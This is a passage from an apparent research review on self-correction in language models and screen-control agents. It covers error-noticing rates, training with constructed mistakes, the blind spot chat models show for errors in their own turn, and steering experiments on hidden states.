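Most of these experiments helped the models with a hint, a borrowed text or a change to their hidden states. Kim and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment with inserted doubts, also counted self-corrections that happened without help. They had ten models attempt 600 maths problems eight times each, for 4,800 solutions per model. They then used GPT-5 to search the correct solutions for complete self-corrections, in which the model takes a wrong path, recognises the error, abandons the path and reaches the right answer. They also used it to classify each correction by whether it followed a visible problem or began with doubt alone.

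| Model | Type | Self-corrections in 4,800 solutions | After a visible problem | From doubt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | pretrained | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pretrained | 44 | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | pretrained | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | pretrained | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | pretrained | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | chat | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 755 | 576 | 179 |
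| Qwen3-14B | reasoning | 622 | 484 | 138 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | reasoning | 731 | 475 | 256 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | reasoning | 680 | 471 | 209 |

The pretrained and chat models corrected themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of their solutions, compared with 13 to 16 per cent for the reasoning models. Of the 124 corrections by the pretrained and chat models, 108 followed a visible problem.

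The models corrected few of their many mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B gave 2,568 wrong answers and reached the right answer after repairing an error in 11 other solutions, so it corrected about 0.4 per cent of the 2,579 solutions that went wrong at some point. Qwen3-14B-Base gave 1,401 wrong answers and corrected 25 other solutions, a rate of 1.8 per cent. These figures leave out failed attempts at correction, because GPT-5 searched only correct solutions, so the models may have checked themselves more often than the counts suggest.

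In some of the failures, a model identifies a difficulty but does not act on it. In one solution, Qwen3-8B-Base tried to use a formula that required a sum it did not have. It wrote that it needed another approach, then wrote the same formula again, and was still doing this at step 245. GPT-5 classified 58 per cent of the wrong answers by five pretrained and chat models as collapses, a category that includes such loops, invented facts and drift into a different problem.

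Giving a model the correct solution does little by itself to make it flag a wrong one. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the verified solution into the input of Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, and measured its next-token predictions throughout wrong answers to competition problems. At the end of a wrong answer, the model assigned an average probability of 94.5 per cent to stopping. Where the text contained a word such as "Wait", it assigned that word only 22.0 per cent. Qwen3-8B has had training beyond pretraining, so this result cannot settle how much self-checking pretraining provides.

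The low counts are compatible with the successes Shah and colleagues reported, because their checkpoints were usually given the word "Wait," to start from. A pretrained model has some ability to repair errors but rarely looks for them. Fine-tuning can hardly lower a rate of spontaneous correction that is already below 1 per cent. It can still make the model less responsive to a hint or a visible failure, and it can remove the rare behaviour that reinforcement learning would otherwise have strengthened. A reasoning model also looks for errors habitually, so it has more to lose, and a decline is much easier to measure.

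### Whether the checking does any good

Losing self-checking matters only if the checking was useful, and much of the checking that reasoning models write seems to serve no purpose. Kim and colleagues took a separate sample of 80 solutions from each of the four reasoning models, all containing a doubt that no visible problem had prompted. They asked GPT-5 whether the reasoning just before the doubt was wrong. GPT-5 judged it wrong in 37.3 per cent of cases for the smaller DeepSeek model and 15.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The average across the four models was 24.4 per cent, so about three in four of these doubts questioned correct work. In both model families, the larger model's doubts were less accurate than the smaller one's.

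Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, reached a similar conclusion from a different measurement. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and had a language model mark every line that proposed an answer. They counted everything after the first proposed answer as reflection. More than 90 per cent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up between 17 and 48 per cent of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

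This way of counting misses much of what self-checking means here. If a model makes a sign error in line three and corrects it in line ten, before proposing any answer, the correction counts towards the success of the first try. A gain of a few percentage points in accuracy can also remove a large share of the remaining errors. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first proposed answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent. Letting the model continue therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, although some of the loss may have come from stopping the model before it had settled on an answer.

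In their training experiments, the researchers took correct solutions that repeated the right answer many times and cut them off after the first proposed answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two chat models on each version, with the same number of tokens in every dataset. Models trained on the longest version, which had the most reflection, scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, although the longest version covered only half as many problems. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the share of demonstrations that contained a real correction from 0 to 100 per cent. The chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed at about 4 to 6 per cent. Reflection in demonstrations can therefore help for reasons unrelated to catching errors, so a fall in accuracy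 after removing it doesn't by itself show that the model has become worse at correcting errors.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, go further and describe changes of strategy in the middle of a solution as symptoms of instability. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning, collected more than a million solutions along the way, and had GPT-4o mark those in which the model switched to a different approach. Such shifts were rare, and on maths problems they went with poor results. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right in 14 per cent of the solutions with a shift and 33 per cent of those without one. On cryptic crosswords the raw difference ran the other way, 20 against 10 per cent, but it disappeared into statistical noise once the analysis compared attempts at the same clue.

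The shifts may not have caused the poor results, because a model may be more likely to change its approach when a solution is already going badly. Comparing attempts at the same maths problem, which removes differences in difficulty, reduced the gap between attempts with and without a shift from 18 points to 8. The remaining 8 points may have the same cause, because even on a single problem, the model may switch more often in attempts that have already gone wrong.

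When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried the same small model a second time with an added instruction to reconsider, its accuracy on maths rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Since about two thirds of the first answers were wrong, the model corrected roughly 23 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled roughly 23 per cent of its right ones. These similar rates show that it was not particularly good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because it had more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil.

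Kim and colleagues defend unreliable doubts on the ground that many errors never produce a visible contradiction. A check that responds only to contradictions cannot catch them, however accurate it is, so even a noisy signal adds something. Whether it adds more than it costs depends on what the model does after a doubt. If a share P of doubts falls on wrong reasoning, the average change in accuracy per doubt is

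P · r − (1 − P) · s

where r is the chance that a doubt turns a wrong solution into a right one, and s is the chance that it turns a right one into a wrong one. With P at 24.4 per cent, the result is positive as long as s is less than about a third of r. The small model in the reconsidering experiment would fail this test, since its r and s were about equal. The eight reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied seem to pass a similar one, because their reflections rarely changed an answer and raised accuracy in every model. Needless doubts cost these models mostly time.

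When Kim and colleagues stopped two reasoning models from writing nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", performance dropped by around 10 per cent. The models partly got around the block with phrases such as "hold on", so expressing doubt may help more than this drop suggests. In the experiments on self-affirming passages described earlier, blocking "wait" only where its probability was low did not lower performance, which is consistent with doubt being unnecessary at many points but useful at some. Kim and colleagues also found that fine-tuning reasoning models on correct solutions without expressions of doubt lowered their scores.

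All of these measurements come from tasks in which nothing outside the model can reveal a mistake. Kim and colleagues expect doubt to matter less for a model that uses tools or acts in an environment, because a failed command or an unexpected result can expose an error the model would not have suspected. They did not test this prediction, which also assumes that the model still responds to such signals after fine-tuning.

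## Phone-control models that stopped noticing failed actions

Wu and colleagues studied phone-control models, which receive a new screenshot after every tap. The screenshot usually shows whether the tap worked, but a model can still overlook that evidence, and its training for phone control may make this more likely.

### The usual training of a screen-control model

A phone-control model starts as a general model that accepts images as well as text. Developers then usually train it in two stages. The first is called GUI (graphical user interface) pre-training, although it comes after the general model's own training is finished. Most of its examples are grounding tasks, in which the model receives a screenshot and a description such as "the search button" and outputs the position of that element. In other examples, the model captions the screenshot, transcribes its text, or answers a question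 about it. The second stage is imitation fine-tuning on trajectories, which teaches the model to carry out tasks.

Wu and colleagues started from InternVL2.5-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They list their ordinary pre-training data as about 5.3 million labelled screen elements for grounding and 62,401 questions about screenshots. For the second stage, they used 265,345 steps from five public collections of phone trajectories. At each step, the model receives the task, the current screenshot, four earlier screenshots, its past actions and any notes it has saved.

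### Three tests of self-checking

Wu and colleagues wrote a test for each of the three abilities they distinguish. In the verification test, the model sees two consecutive screenshots and a purpose, and answers yes or no: did the action between the screenshots achieve that purpose? In the calendar example, the screenshots would be the home screen and the month of birthdays, and the purpose would be "open the work calendar". The test has 1,206 questions, and the right answer is yes for half of them.

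The screenshots in this test come from ordinary demonstrations, so the actions may all have been correct. For questions whose answer is no, the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a false purpose that a different action would have achieved. They told it to make the purpose plausible enough to mislead someone who did not know the app, and human annotators then filtered the questions. The test therefore measures whether a model notices that a result doesn't match a purpose, as it would have to after a real failure.

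In the undo test, the model sees an action with the screens before and after it, and has to choose which of six further actions would restore the earlier screen. The test has 420 questions, and guessing would get about 17 per cent right. In the retry test, the model has to locate an element on a screen. If it gets the position wrong, it sees its wrong answers and tries again, up to two more times.

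| Model | Recognises that an action worked | Recognises that it did not | Chooses the undo action | Share of "yes" in verification | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, the starting model | 74.46% | 51.07% | 48.33% | 62% | 0.68 |
| The same model after ordinary GUI pre-training | 94.36% | 21.55% | 40.71% | 86% | 0.80 |
| The same model after GUI pre-training with self-checking tasks | 81.59% | 93.53% | 93.81% | 44% | 2.42 |
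| InternVL3-8B, a newer general model | 93.36% | 26.86% | 63.80% | 83% | 0.89 |

After ordinary GUI pre-training, the model recognised fewer than half as many failed actions as before but became much better at recognising successful ones. This makes it less clear that the model had lost the ability to verify actions, because a greater tendency to judge any action successful could produce both changes.

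The phone model gained little from being told its answers were wrong. On ScreenSpot, a set of grounding questions, it got 83.58 per cent right at the first try and 84.75 per cent after two informed retries, so it corrected about 7 per cent of its errors. When the researchers drew three answers without telling it about any mistake, at least one was right for 87.24 per cent of the questions. InternVL3-8B also did worse with informed retries than with independent ones, at 75.13 against 77.90 per cent. The retry results do not include the starting model, InternVL2.5-8B, so they cannot show a decline from it.

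### A greater readiness to answer yes

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a model's ability to tell successes from failures from its general readiness to say yes. Suppose that each pair of screenshots gives the model some amount of evidence that the action worked, and that the model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from question to question along a bell curve. On average it is higher after actions that worked, by d′ standard deviations. If both curves have the same spread, then

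d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of successes for which the model answers yes, F is the share of failures for which it wrongly answers yes, and z converts a share into the matching position on the standard bell curve. A model that cannot tell successes from failures has a d′ of zero, whatever its threshold for answering yes.

Wu and colleagues do not make this calculation, but they report the percentages needed for it. For the starting model, H is 0.7446 and F is 1 − 0.5107 = 0.4893, so d′ is 0.6576 − (−0.0268), or about 0.68. After ordinary GUI pre-training, H is 0.9436 and F is 0.7845, so d′ is 1.586 − 0.788, or about 0.80. With around 600 questions of each kind, each d′ value is uncertain by about 0.1, so the small rise is no evidence of an improvement. There is no sign of a decline either, but the threshold fell by about 0.8 standard deviations.

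The verification test therefore shows mainly a shift towards answering yes. If d′ had stayed at 0.68 and the threshold had moved far enough to produce the higher recognition of successes, the model would have recognised about 18 per cent of the failures. It recognised slightly more. This conclusion assumes that the two curves have equal spread, which a single pair of percentages per model cannot test. If the spreads differ, the same figures could hide a real loss in the model's ability to tell successes from failures. Recording the probability that each model gives to "yes" on every question would show whether there was such a loss, because it would measure how well the model separates the two kinds of question at every threshold.

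When a model is this poor at telling failed actions from successful ones, judging more actions successful can make it more accurate. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 actions fail. At the rates in the table, the starting model would flag about 5 of the failures and 23 of the successful actions, so it would judge about 72 of the 100 correctly. The retrained model would flag about 2 failures and 5 successful actions, so it would judge about 87 correctly. But an agent that misses a failure may fail the whole task, while a needless check adds a step or two, so the retrained model could still be the worse agent.

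The score also fell on the undo test, by 32 questions out of 420, and a bias towards "yes" cannot explain that drop because the test has no "yes" option. The model therefore probably lost some ability, though the loss need not be specific to self-checking. Training on millions of screen positions may have made it worse at multiple-choice questions. A strong bias towards "yes" can also occur in a general model without the GUI pre-training that Wu and colleagues used, as the last row of the table shows.

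### What the drop does not show about demonstrations

All these losses appeared after GUI pre-training, before the model had trained on any trajectories. In most of the ordinary pre-training examples, the model only had to find a position on a single screenshot, so there were no mistakes to repair or successful runs to copy. Wu and colleagues' claim about imitation fine-tuning is an inference, because they did not run the three tests before and after that stage.

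The inference is reasonable given how the training loss works. The thoughts in a demonstration often comment on the previous action, and if that action always worked, the comment always confirms it. Wu and colleagues similarly think that InfiGUIAgent, an earlier agent trained on written reflections, learned mainly to confirm success because most steps in its data were error-free. The measured drop fits general forgetting better, because ordinary pre-training almost never required the model to compare two screens.

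### Teaching the tests directly

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues added self-checking examples at every stage of training. In GUI pre-training, they included the same kinds of questions as in the tests, with 31,836 pairs for verification and 8,642 undo questions. The model's recognition of failed actions rose to 93.53 per cent, and its choice of the undo action rose to 93.81 per cent. Its d′ of 2.42 indicates that it had become far better at telling success from failure, an improvement that a shift in its decision threshold could not have produced. On the retry test, it repaired about 30 per cent of its errors and did better with informed retries than with independent ones.

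The training and test questions use the same wording and draw on separate parts of the same two collections of trajectories. The true purposes came from descriptions of the actions, while Gemini-2.5-Pro generated the false ones, so a model could learn to tell them apart partly by their style.

A later test on a different kind of question gave a much worse result. For *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,082 steps from agents' attempts at AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks. People checked whether each action had its intended effect and helped with the task. Wu and colleagues' model, GUI-Reflection-8B, recognised 84.83 per cent of the valid steps but only 29.21 per cent of the invalid ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5.

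Guo and colleagues asked a harder question, because they counted an action as invalid if it worked but did not help with the task. They also used their own prompt, which GUI-Reflection-8B had not trained on. The model had probably gone through trajectory training after learning verification and before this test, so its verification skill may not have transferred to the new question and prompt, may have weakened during the later training, or both.

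### Building a mistake out of a clean trajectory

For the second stage, Wu and colleagues needed trajectories with mistakes in them but had almost none. A clean trajectory shows neither a wrong action nor the screen that would follow it, so they found two ways to supply both without operating a phone.

One method keeps the action and changes the goal. Suppose a demonstration opens Planner to enter a work meeting. A language model rewrites the task so that the user wants to add a birthday to the private calendar. Opening Planner is now a mistake, and the collection already includes the screenshot that follows it. The language model then writes the next thought, in which the agent recognises the mistake, and chooses an action to correct it, such as Press Back. If it chooses Press Back, the researchers assume the phone returns to the earlier screen, and they add another step in which the agent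 recalls the mistake and opens the right app. This method produced 17,557 examples.

The other method keeps the goal and inserts an action that does nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page or tapping a label that is not a button. The action leaves the screen unchanged, so the existing screenshot can be used both before and after it. The language model then adds a remark about the useless action to the thought that accompanied the original next step. This produced another 15,394 examples. Together, examples from the two methods would make up about 11 per cent of the second-stage data.

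In both kinds of example, the mistake is part of the context and the model trains only on what follows, which avoids Pomerleau's objection to swerving on purpose. But the model that writes the correction is told that something went wrong, and for the changed goals its instructions also explain the error, so its thoughts don't demonstrate how to find a mistake unaided. The mistakes are also easy to find because each one is visible on the next screen.

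### Corrections before and after the first error

The last stage uses the model's own mistakes. Wu and colleagues built a practice environment with 215 types of task (135 easier, 80 harder) in 11 phone apps. The model attempts tasks, and a program or another model judges the results. From successful attempts, the researchers keep only the steps that a further check finds correct. From failed attempts, they keep everything up to the first wrong action and then add two corrections.

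The correction before the error gives the action the model should have taken. The correction after the error starts from the screen the wrong action led to, and gives a thought that recognises the mistake and an action that deals with it. As in DAgger, the model then trains on the collected steps and the cycle repeats, but with more practice on the types of task it fails most often.

To measure the effect of these additions, the researchers trained three versions on the easier tasks for three cycles and tested them on the harder ones:

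| Constructed mistakes in fine-tuning | Online training | Success on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No | Successful attempts only | 14.58% |
| Yes | Successful attempts only | 23.61% |
| Yes | Filtered steps and corrections of failed attempts | 34.72% |

Success more than doubled, but the comparison does not establish why. The versions with constructed mistakes trained on up to 32,951 additional examples, and no version received as many additional error-free ones. The online corrections also add material from failed attempts, which the simpler method discards. The correction before the error, which is half of the idea, teaches the model to do the task properly the first time, not to recover. The success rate does not distinguish between repairing more mistakes and making fewer.

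All three versions also started from the model that had already practised verifying, undoing and retrying actions, so the experiment does not show what that practice contributed, or whether the losses in ordinary GUI pre-training would have made an agent fail more often.

On AndroidWorld, the finished model completed 34.5 per cent of tasks, slightly more than the best comparable model of its size. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) has since reported 100 per cent on the same benchmark for a multi-agent system that divides each task into parts.

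### Successful trajectories as a control

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison missing from Wu and colleagues' experiment, using agents that operate desktop computers. They collected failed attempts at long tasks that often involved several programs, and located the action that caused each failure. They then restored the computer to its state just after that action, or up to 25 steps later, and had an agent continue from there. The agent received the history as if it were its own, without any warning. A language model judged whether the agent's first thoughts recognised a problem in the earlier work.

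The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 trajectories that began with an error and ended with a verified recovery. They fine-tuned another copy on successful trajectories from the same tasks, with the same total number of tokens.

| Training data | Notices the inherited error | Completes the task after the error | Completes tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
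| Successful trajectories | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recovery trajectories | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

In the last two columns, a task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The gap between the two fine-tuned models is good evidence that models learn something from recoveries that they do not learn from more demonstrations of success. As in Wu and colleagues' data, the errors were part of the context and the model trained only on the continuation. The starting model wrote most of these continuations with the help of hints about the error, and a stronger model wrote the ones where the starting model failed. The researchers then removed the hints.

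The middle row counts against the claim that imitating success makes a model notice fewer errors, because training on successful trajectories slightly raised the share of errors the model noticed. The test is not a clean one, since Hu and colleagues selected the trajectories only for success and they may include errors. The starting model also noticed only a fifth of the errors, which left limited room for a decline. Even so, Hu and colleagues measured the model directly before and after fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues did not do, and they did not find the predicted fall.

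Noticing an error also made little difference to success. Averaged across six agents, 15.6 per cent of attempts succeeded when the agent recognised the problem, compared with 12.2 per cent when it did not. Agents often described what was wrong but then left the damaged file or booking as it was, or repaired only part of it.

### Constructed mistakes and real ones

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their examples cover mainly errors on the screen and misunderstood buttons, and may neglect errors in planning. Hu and colleagues estimate that 71.2 per cent of the errors in that data are errors of execution, such as a click in the wrong place, compared with 19.1 per cent of the 619 real failures they examined. Errors of planning or perception made up 57.3 per cent of the real failures. Half of the errors that came to light did so only after 17 steps or more, so an agent that has learned to look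 for trouble on the next screen will miss them.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source of the mistakes in training data matters. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on sets of 100,000 steps drawn from different sources, then had the model take over tasks after an error. When trained on human demonstrations without reflection, the model detected 15.6 per cent of the errors. Replacing a tenth of the steps with reflections on the human demonstrators' mistakes raised this to 17.2 per cent. When that tenth came from recoveries after agents' mistakes, the figure was 26.6 per cent, and the share of tasks that the model completed after an error rose from 11.5 to 19.5 per cent.

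The mistakes came from three other agents, so the model did not need examples of its own errors to benefit. Bu and colleagues compared these mistakes with human slips but did not train a model on the mistakes Wu and colleagues constructed, so it is unknown how much worse a model trained on those would have done.

They also found that too much reflection data can hurt performance. With the total fixed at 100,000 steps, success on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, was highest, at 21.4 per cent, when reflection made up 10 per cent of the data. At 30 per cent reflection, success fell to 14.8 per cent, lower than with none. Their finished models sometimes wasted steps on needless reflection, and more reflection data may make this worse.

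### Whether specialised models recover less well

If training for screen control weakens self-checking, specialised models should do worse than general ones after a mistake. Comparisons so far have given conflicting results, partly because they measure different things.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can restore an earlier state of the computer. They led each agent off course and first let it continue as usual. Agents almost never went back on their own, and EvoCUA-32B, a specialised model, did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The researchers then showed each agent the earlier state and told it to restore that state. Recovery improved by about 18 percentage points on average, so much of the difficulty was an activation failure, in which a model can correct an error but does not do so when one occurs. General models improved much more than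 specialised ones. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on trajectories that only move forward may have weakened the specialised models' ability to recover, but they did not test any model before and after such training.

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, found that specialised phone models often did better than general ones. They let agents take over a task either just before or just after another agent's first error, and counted finished tasks. In 312 such cases, the results for three models of similar size were:

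| Model | Takes over before the error | Takes over after it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, general | 36.86% | 29.49% | 7.4 points |
| GUI-Owl-7B, specialised | 40.38% | 27.24% | 13.1 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, specialised | 49.68% | 44.23% | 5.5 points |

GUI-Owl-1.5-8B finished the most tasks after an error, but it also finished the most before one. Much of its lead therefore comes from being better at phone tasks in general. Its completion rate fell slightly less after the error than the general model's did, while the older GUI-Owl-7B's fell considerably more. According to Guo and colleagues, the training of GUI-Owl-1.5 includes synthetic reflections on the outcomes of actions, similar to Wu and colleagues' data. That may have helped, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

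An agent can finish a task without restoring the exact state from before its mistake, for example by correcting a wrong entry instead of deleting it. It would succeed by Lim and colleagues' measure but fail by Bang and colleagues'. Specialised models could well be good at carrying on after an error but poor at undoing it.

Guo and colleagues' verification test supports a narrower conclusion, that the specialised models told valid steps from invalid ones at least as well as the general model but were much more likely to accept a step as valid. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B recognised 92.33 per cent of valid steps and 57.78 per cent of invalid ones, and MAI-UI-8B, another specialised model, recognised 95.92 and 47.12 per cent. The general Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 67.05 and 81.02 per cent. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 1.6 and 1.7 for the specialised models and 1.3 for the general one. Wu and colleagues'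 model changed in the same direction during GUI pre-training, but Guo and colleagues' test compared separate models with different training histories.

This tendency can make an agent fail many tasks. Guo and colleagues trained a separate model to judge each action and report failures to the agent, without changing the agent itself. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct completed 46.15 per cent of 117 phone tasks with the judge and about 29 per cent without it. The agent could therefore act on a warning it had not produced itself.

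Some developers still deliberately remove mistakes from their training data. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) have agents attempt computer tasks. When an attempt goes wrong, they return the computer to an earlier state, give the agent feedback and let it try again from there. They keep only the most efficient successful branch for training, so the finished trajectory doesn't include the failed steps or the reset. A model trained on such data and then with reinforcement learning scored 80.2 on a version of OSWorld, compared with 54.6 for its starting model.

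A model trained on clean data can evidently score well on tasks that start without errors. Such a score does not measure whether the model notices its own errors, and Yu and colleagues did not test this. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a model called Kimi-K3 completed 66.9 per cent of tasks from a clean start, but it recognised at most 18.5 per cent of the errors when it took over its own failed attempts.

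## Chat models that correct a user's error but not their own

An agent that overlooks an error in its own history may be unable to recognise errors of that kind, or it may recognise them only when someone else makes them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) distinguished between these possibilities in chat models, which developers fine-tune to answer users' messages. Tsui gave each model the same error twice, once as the user's error and once as the model's own.

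### The same error in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show whose turn it is and where each turn begins and ends. The model has no separate record of which tokens it generated. An experimenter can therefore write the beginning of the model's turn, leave out the end marker, and let the model continue as if the words were its own.

In the external test, the user's message contains a problem together with a wrong solution. In the internal test, the user's message contains only the problem, and the wrong solution stands in the model's turn. Tsui ran both tests on three sets of errors:

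- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 3 for 1 + 1.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each worked solution and carried it through to a wrong final answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 competition-style maths problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 had really produced.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the tested model reached the right answer. The measure of interest compares the two success rates:

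blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on internal errors) / (accuracy on external errors)

The chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer on 65.2 per cent of the GSM8K-SC problems when the error was the user's, and on 1.9 per cent when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot is one minus the ratio of the second accuracy to the first, which is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.971. The blind spot would be zero if the model corrected both kinds of error equally often, and negative if it corrected its own more often. Dividing by the accuracy on user errors is meant to remove differences in knowledge, since a model that can't solve a problem will fail both tests.

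The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open-weight chat models, but the models varied widely. Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6 per cent of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Mistral-Small-24B corrected 4.2 per cent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the average is weak evidence about the newest ones.

In these tests the model always wrote its most probable next token, so a model that would otherwise start a correction 30 per cent of the time might never start one. Tsui repeated the internal tests with moderately random sampling, and the scores barely changed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9 to 2.5 per cent.

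The gap also appears outside mathematics. On puzzles that require keeping track of objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6 per cent of the user's errors but 9.6 per cent of those in its own turn. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) reports that 12 models, tested on 968 dialogues about the use of software tools, reliably identified users' errors but struggled with the assistant's. However, users and assistants make different kinds of mistakes in such dialogues, so this comparison, unlike Tsui's, does not hold the error constant.

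### Answers that are already finished

Tsui's two tests differ in where the model starts writing, as well as in who supposedly made the error. In the external test, the model begins a new turn and has to write something, and an obvious thing to write is its own solution to the problem. In the internal test, the text already ends with an answer. Most chat demonstrations end the turn at that point, so the most probable next token may be the one that ends the turn. Yin and colleagues' measurement on Qwen3-8B is consistent with this, as the model was very likely to stop at the end of a wrong answer.

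This would help to explain an odd pattern in the scores. With its long reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4 per cent of the trivial errors in its own turn (one in 286), but 25.4 per cent of the errors in the hardest set. A lack of knowledge can't explain the lower rate on trivial errors. A one-line answer to a one-line question leaves the model nothing more to write, whereas a long solution gives it more reasons to continue.

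A model that stops after a wrong answer has failed to check it. This may be because the model habitually ends its turn after answering, before it evaluates what it wrote.

### What one added word does

Tsui then appended the word "Wait" to the wrong solution in the model's turn, with no further training. The average blind spot fell by 89.3 per cent. The words "But" and "However" also helped. The average accuracies of the 14 models were:

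| Test set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | The same, plus "Wait" | The same, plus "But" | The same, plus "However" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 61.1% | 60.2% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 43.0% | 43.8% |

One word cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to make these corrections. This is the best evidence for an activation failure.

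The Qwen3 models provide a second piece of evidence because they have two modes in one set of parameters, and the input format determines whether the model reasons at length before answering. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7 per cent of its errors with long reasoning off and 84.3 per cent with it on. With long reasoning off and "Wait" appended, it corrected 86.8 per cent. The model's parameters therefore still hold the ability to correct its own errors, even though it rarely does so in the short mode without "Wait".

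"Wait" may help partly because it keeps the model from stopping. "But" and "However" also keep it going, and on the trivial questions they worked almost as well. On GSM8K-SC they did much worse, so the choice of word matters there. All three words also hint that something is wrong. Testing a neutral word such as "So" would show how much of the gain occurs without a hint.

Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the results may overstate how well "Wait" works. A model that reversed its answer every time the word appeared would score higher on these tests but do badly in ordinary use, where most answers to easy questions are right. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiment, an instruction to reconsider made a small model change about 23 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Tsui's figures show that models can correct these errors when prompted, but not that they can tell when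 an answer needs correcting.

### Steering by conversational role

If a chat model treats an error differently depending on whose turn it appears in, its hidden states should differ too. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Tsui describes a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to conversational role, with the user's errors towards one end and the model's towards the other. Tsui then shifted the hidden states along this direction at the thirteenth layer while the model processed an error in its own turn. This made the model's internal representation of the error more like that of a user's error, without changing the input text.

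For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K-SC, accuracy changed as follows, where a strength of 0 means no steering:

| Strength of the shift | Towards the user's role | In the opposite direction | In a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 25.8% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 31.4% | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The random direction shows that not just any disturbance of this size would make the model correct its error. The role direction also worked on the other two test sets, although Tsui had computed it from GSM8K-SC alone. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker for a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a message from someone else.

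Steering closed only part of the gap. Llama scored 65.2 per cent on the same errors when they were actually in the user's message, so the best result in the table closes a little under half of the gap. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the other model in the experiment, steering closed about 59 per cent of it. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0 to 60.8 per cent, compared with 89.5 per cent when the errors were in the user's message. On the trivial questions, where Qwen had little gap to close, steering towards the user's role did no better than steering at random.

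Appending "Wait" does not seem to work by making the model regard its text as someone else's. Tsui measured how far the word moves the hidden states along the role direction, in the same units as the steering strength. The average shift was almost nothing, at 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen. On PRM800K-SC, steering Llama by 1, about eleven times the shift "Wait" produced, left its accuracy at 1.8 per cent, while appending "Wait" raised it from 2.0 to 19.4 per cent.

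Two nearly independent cues seem to trigger a correction. One is whose error it appears to be, and the other is a word, such as "Wait," that usually comes before a reconsideration. Tsui suggests that models learn this association in pretraining, which fits Shah and colleagues' finding that their checkpoints responded to "Wait," before any chat training. The evidence that the two cues work separately is still thin, because it comes from one layer in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and "Wait" could affect how later layers treat roles.

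### Moving a claim out of the model's own thoughts

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of role differently in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among an agent's own thoughts, and kept 30 tasks per setting in which the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they first repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output, or an entry in a memory block supplied by the system.

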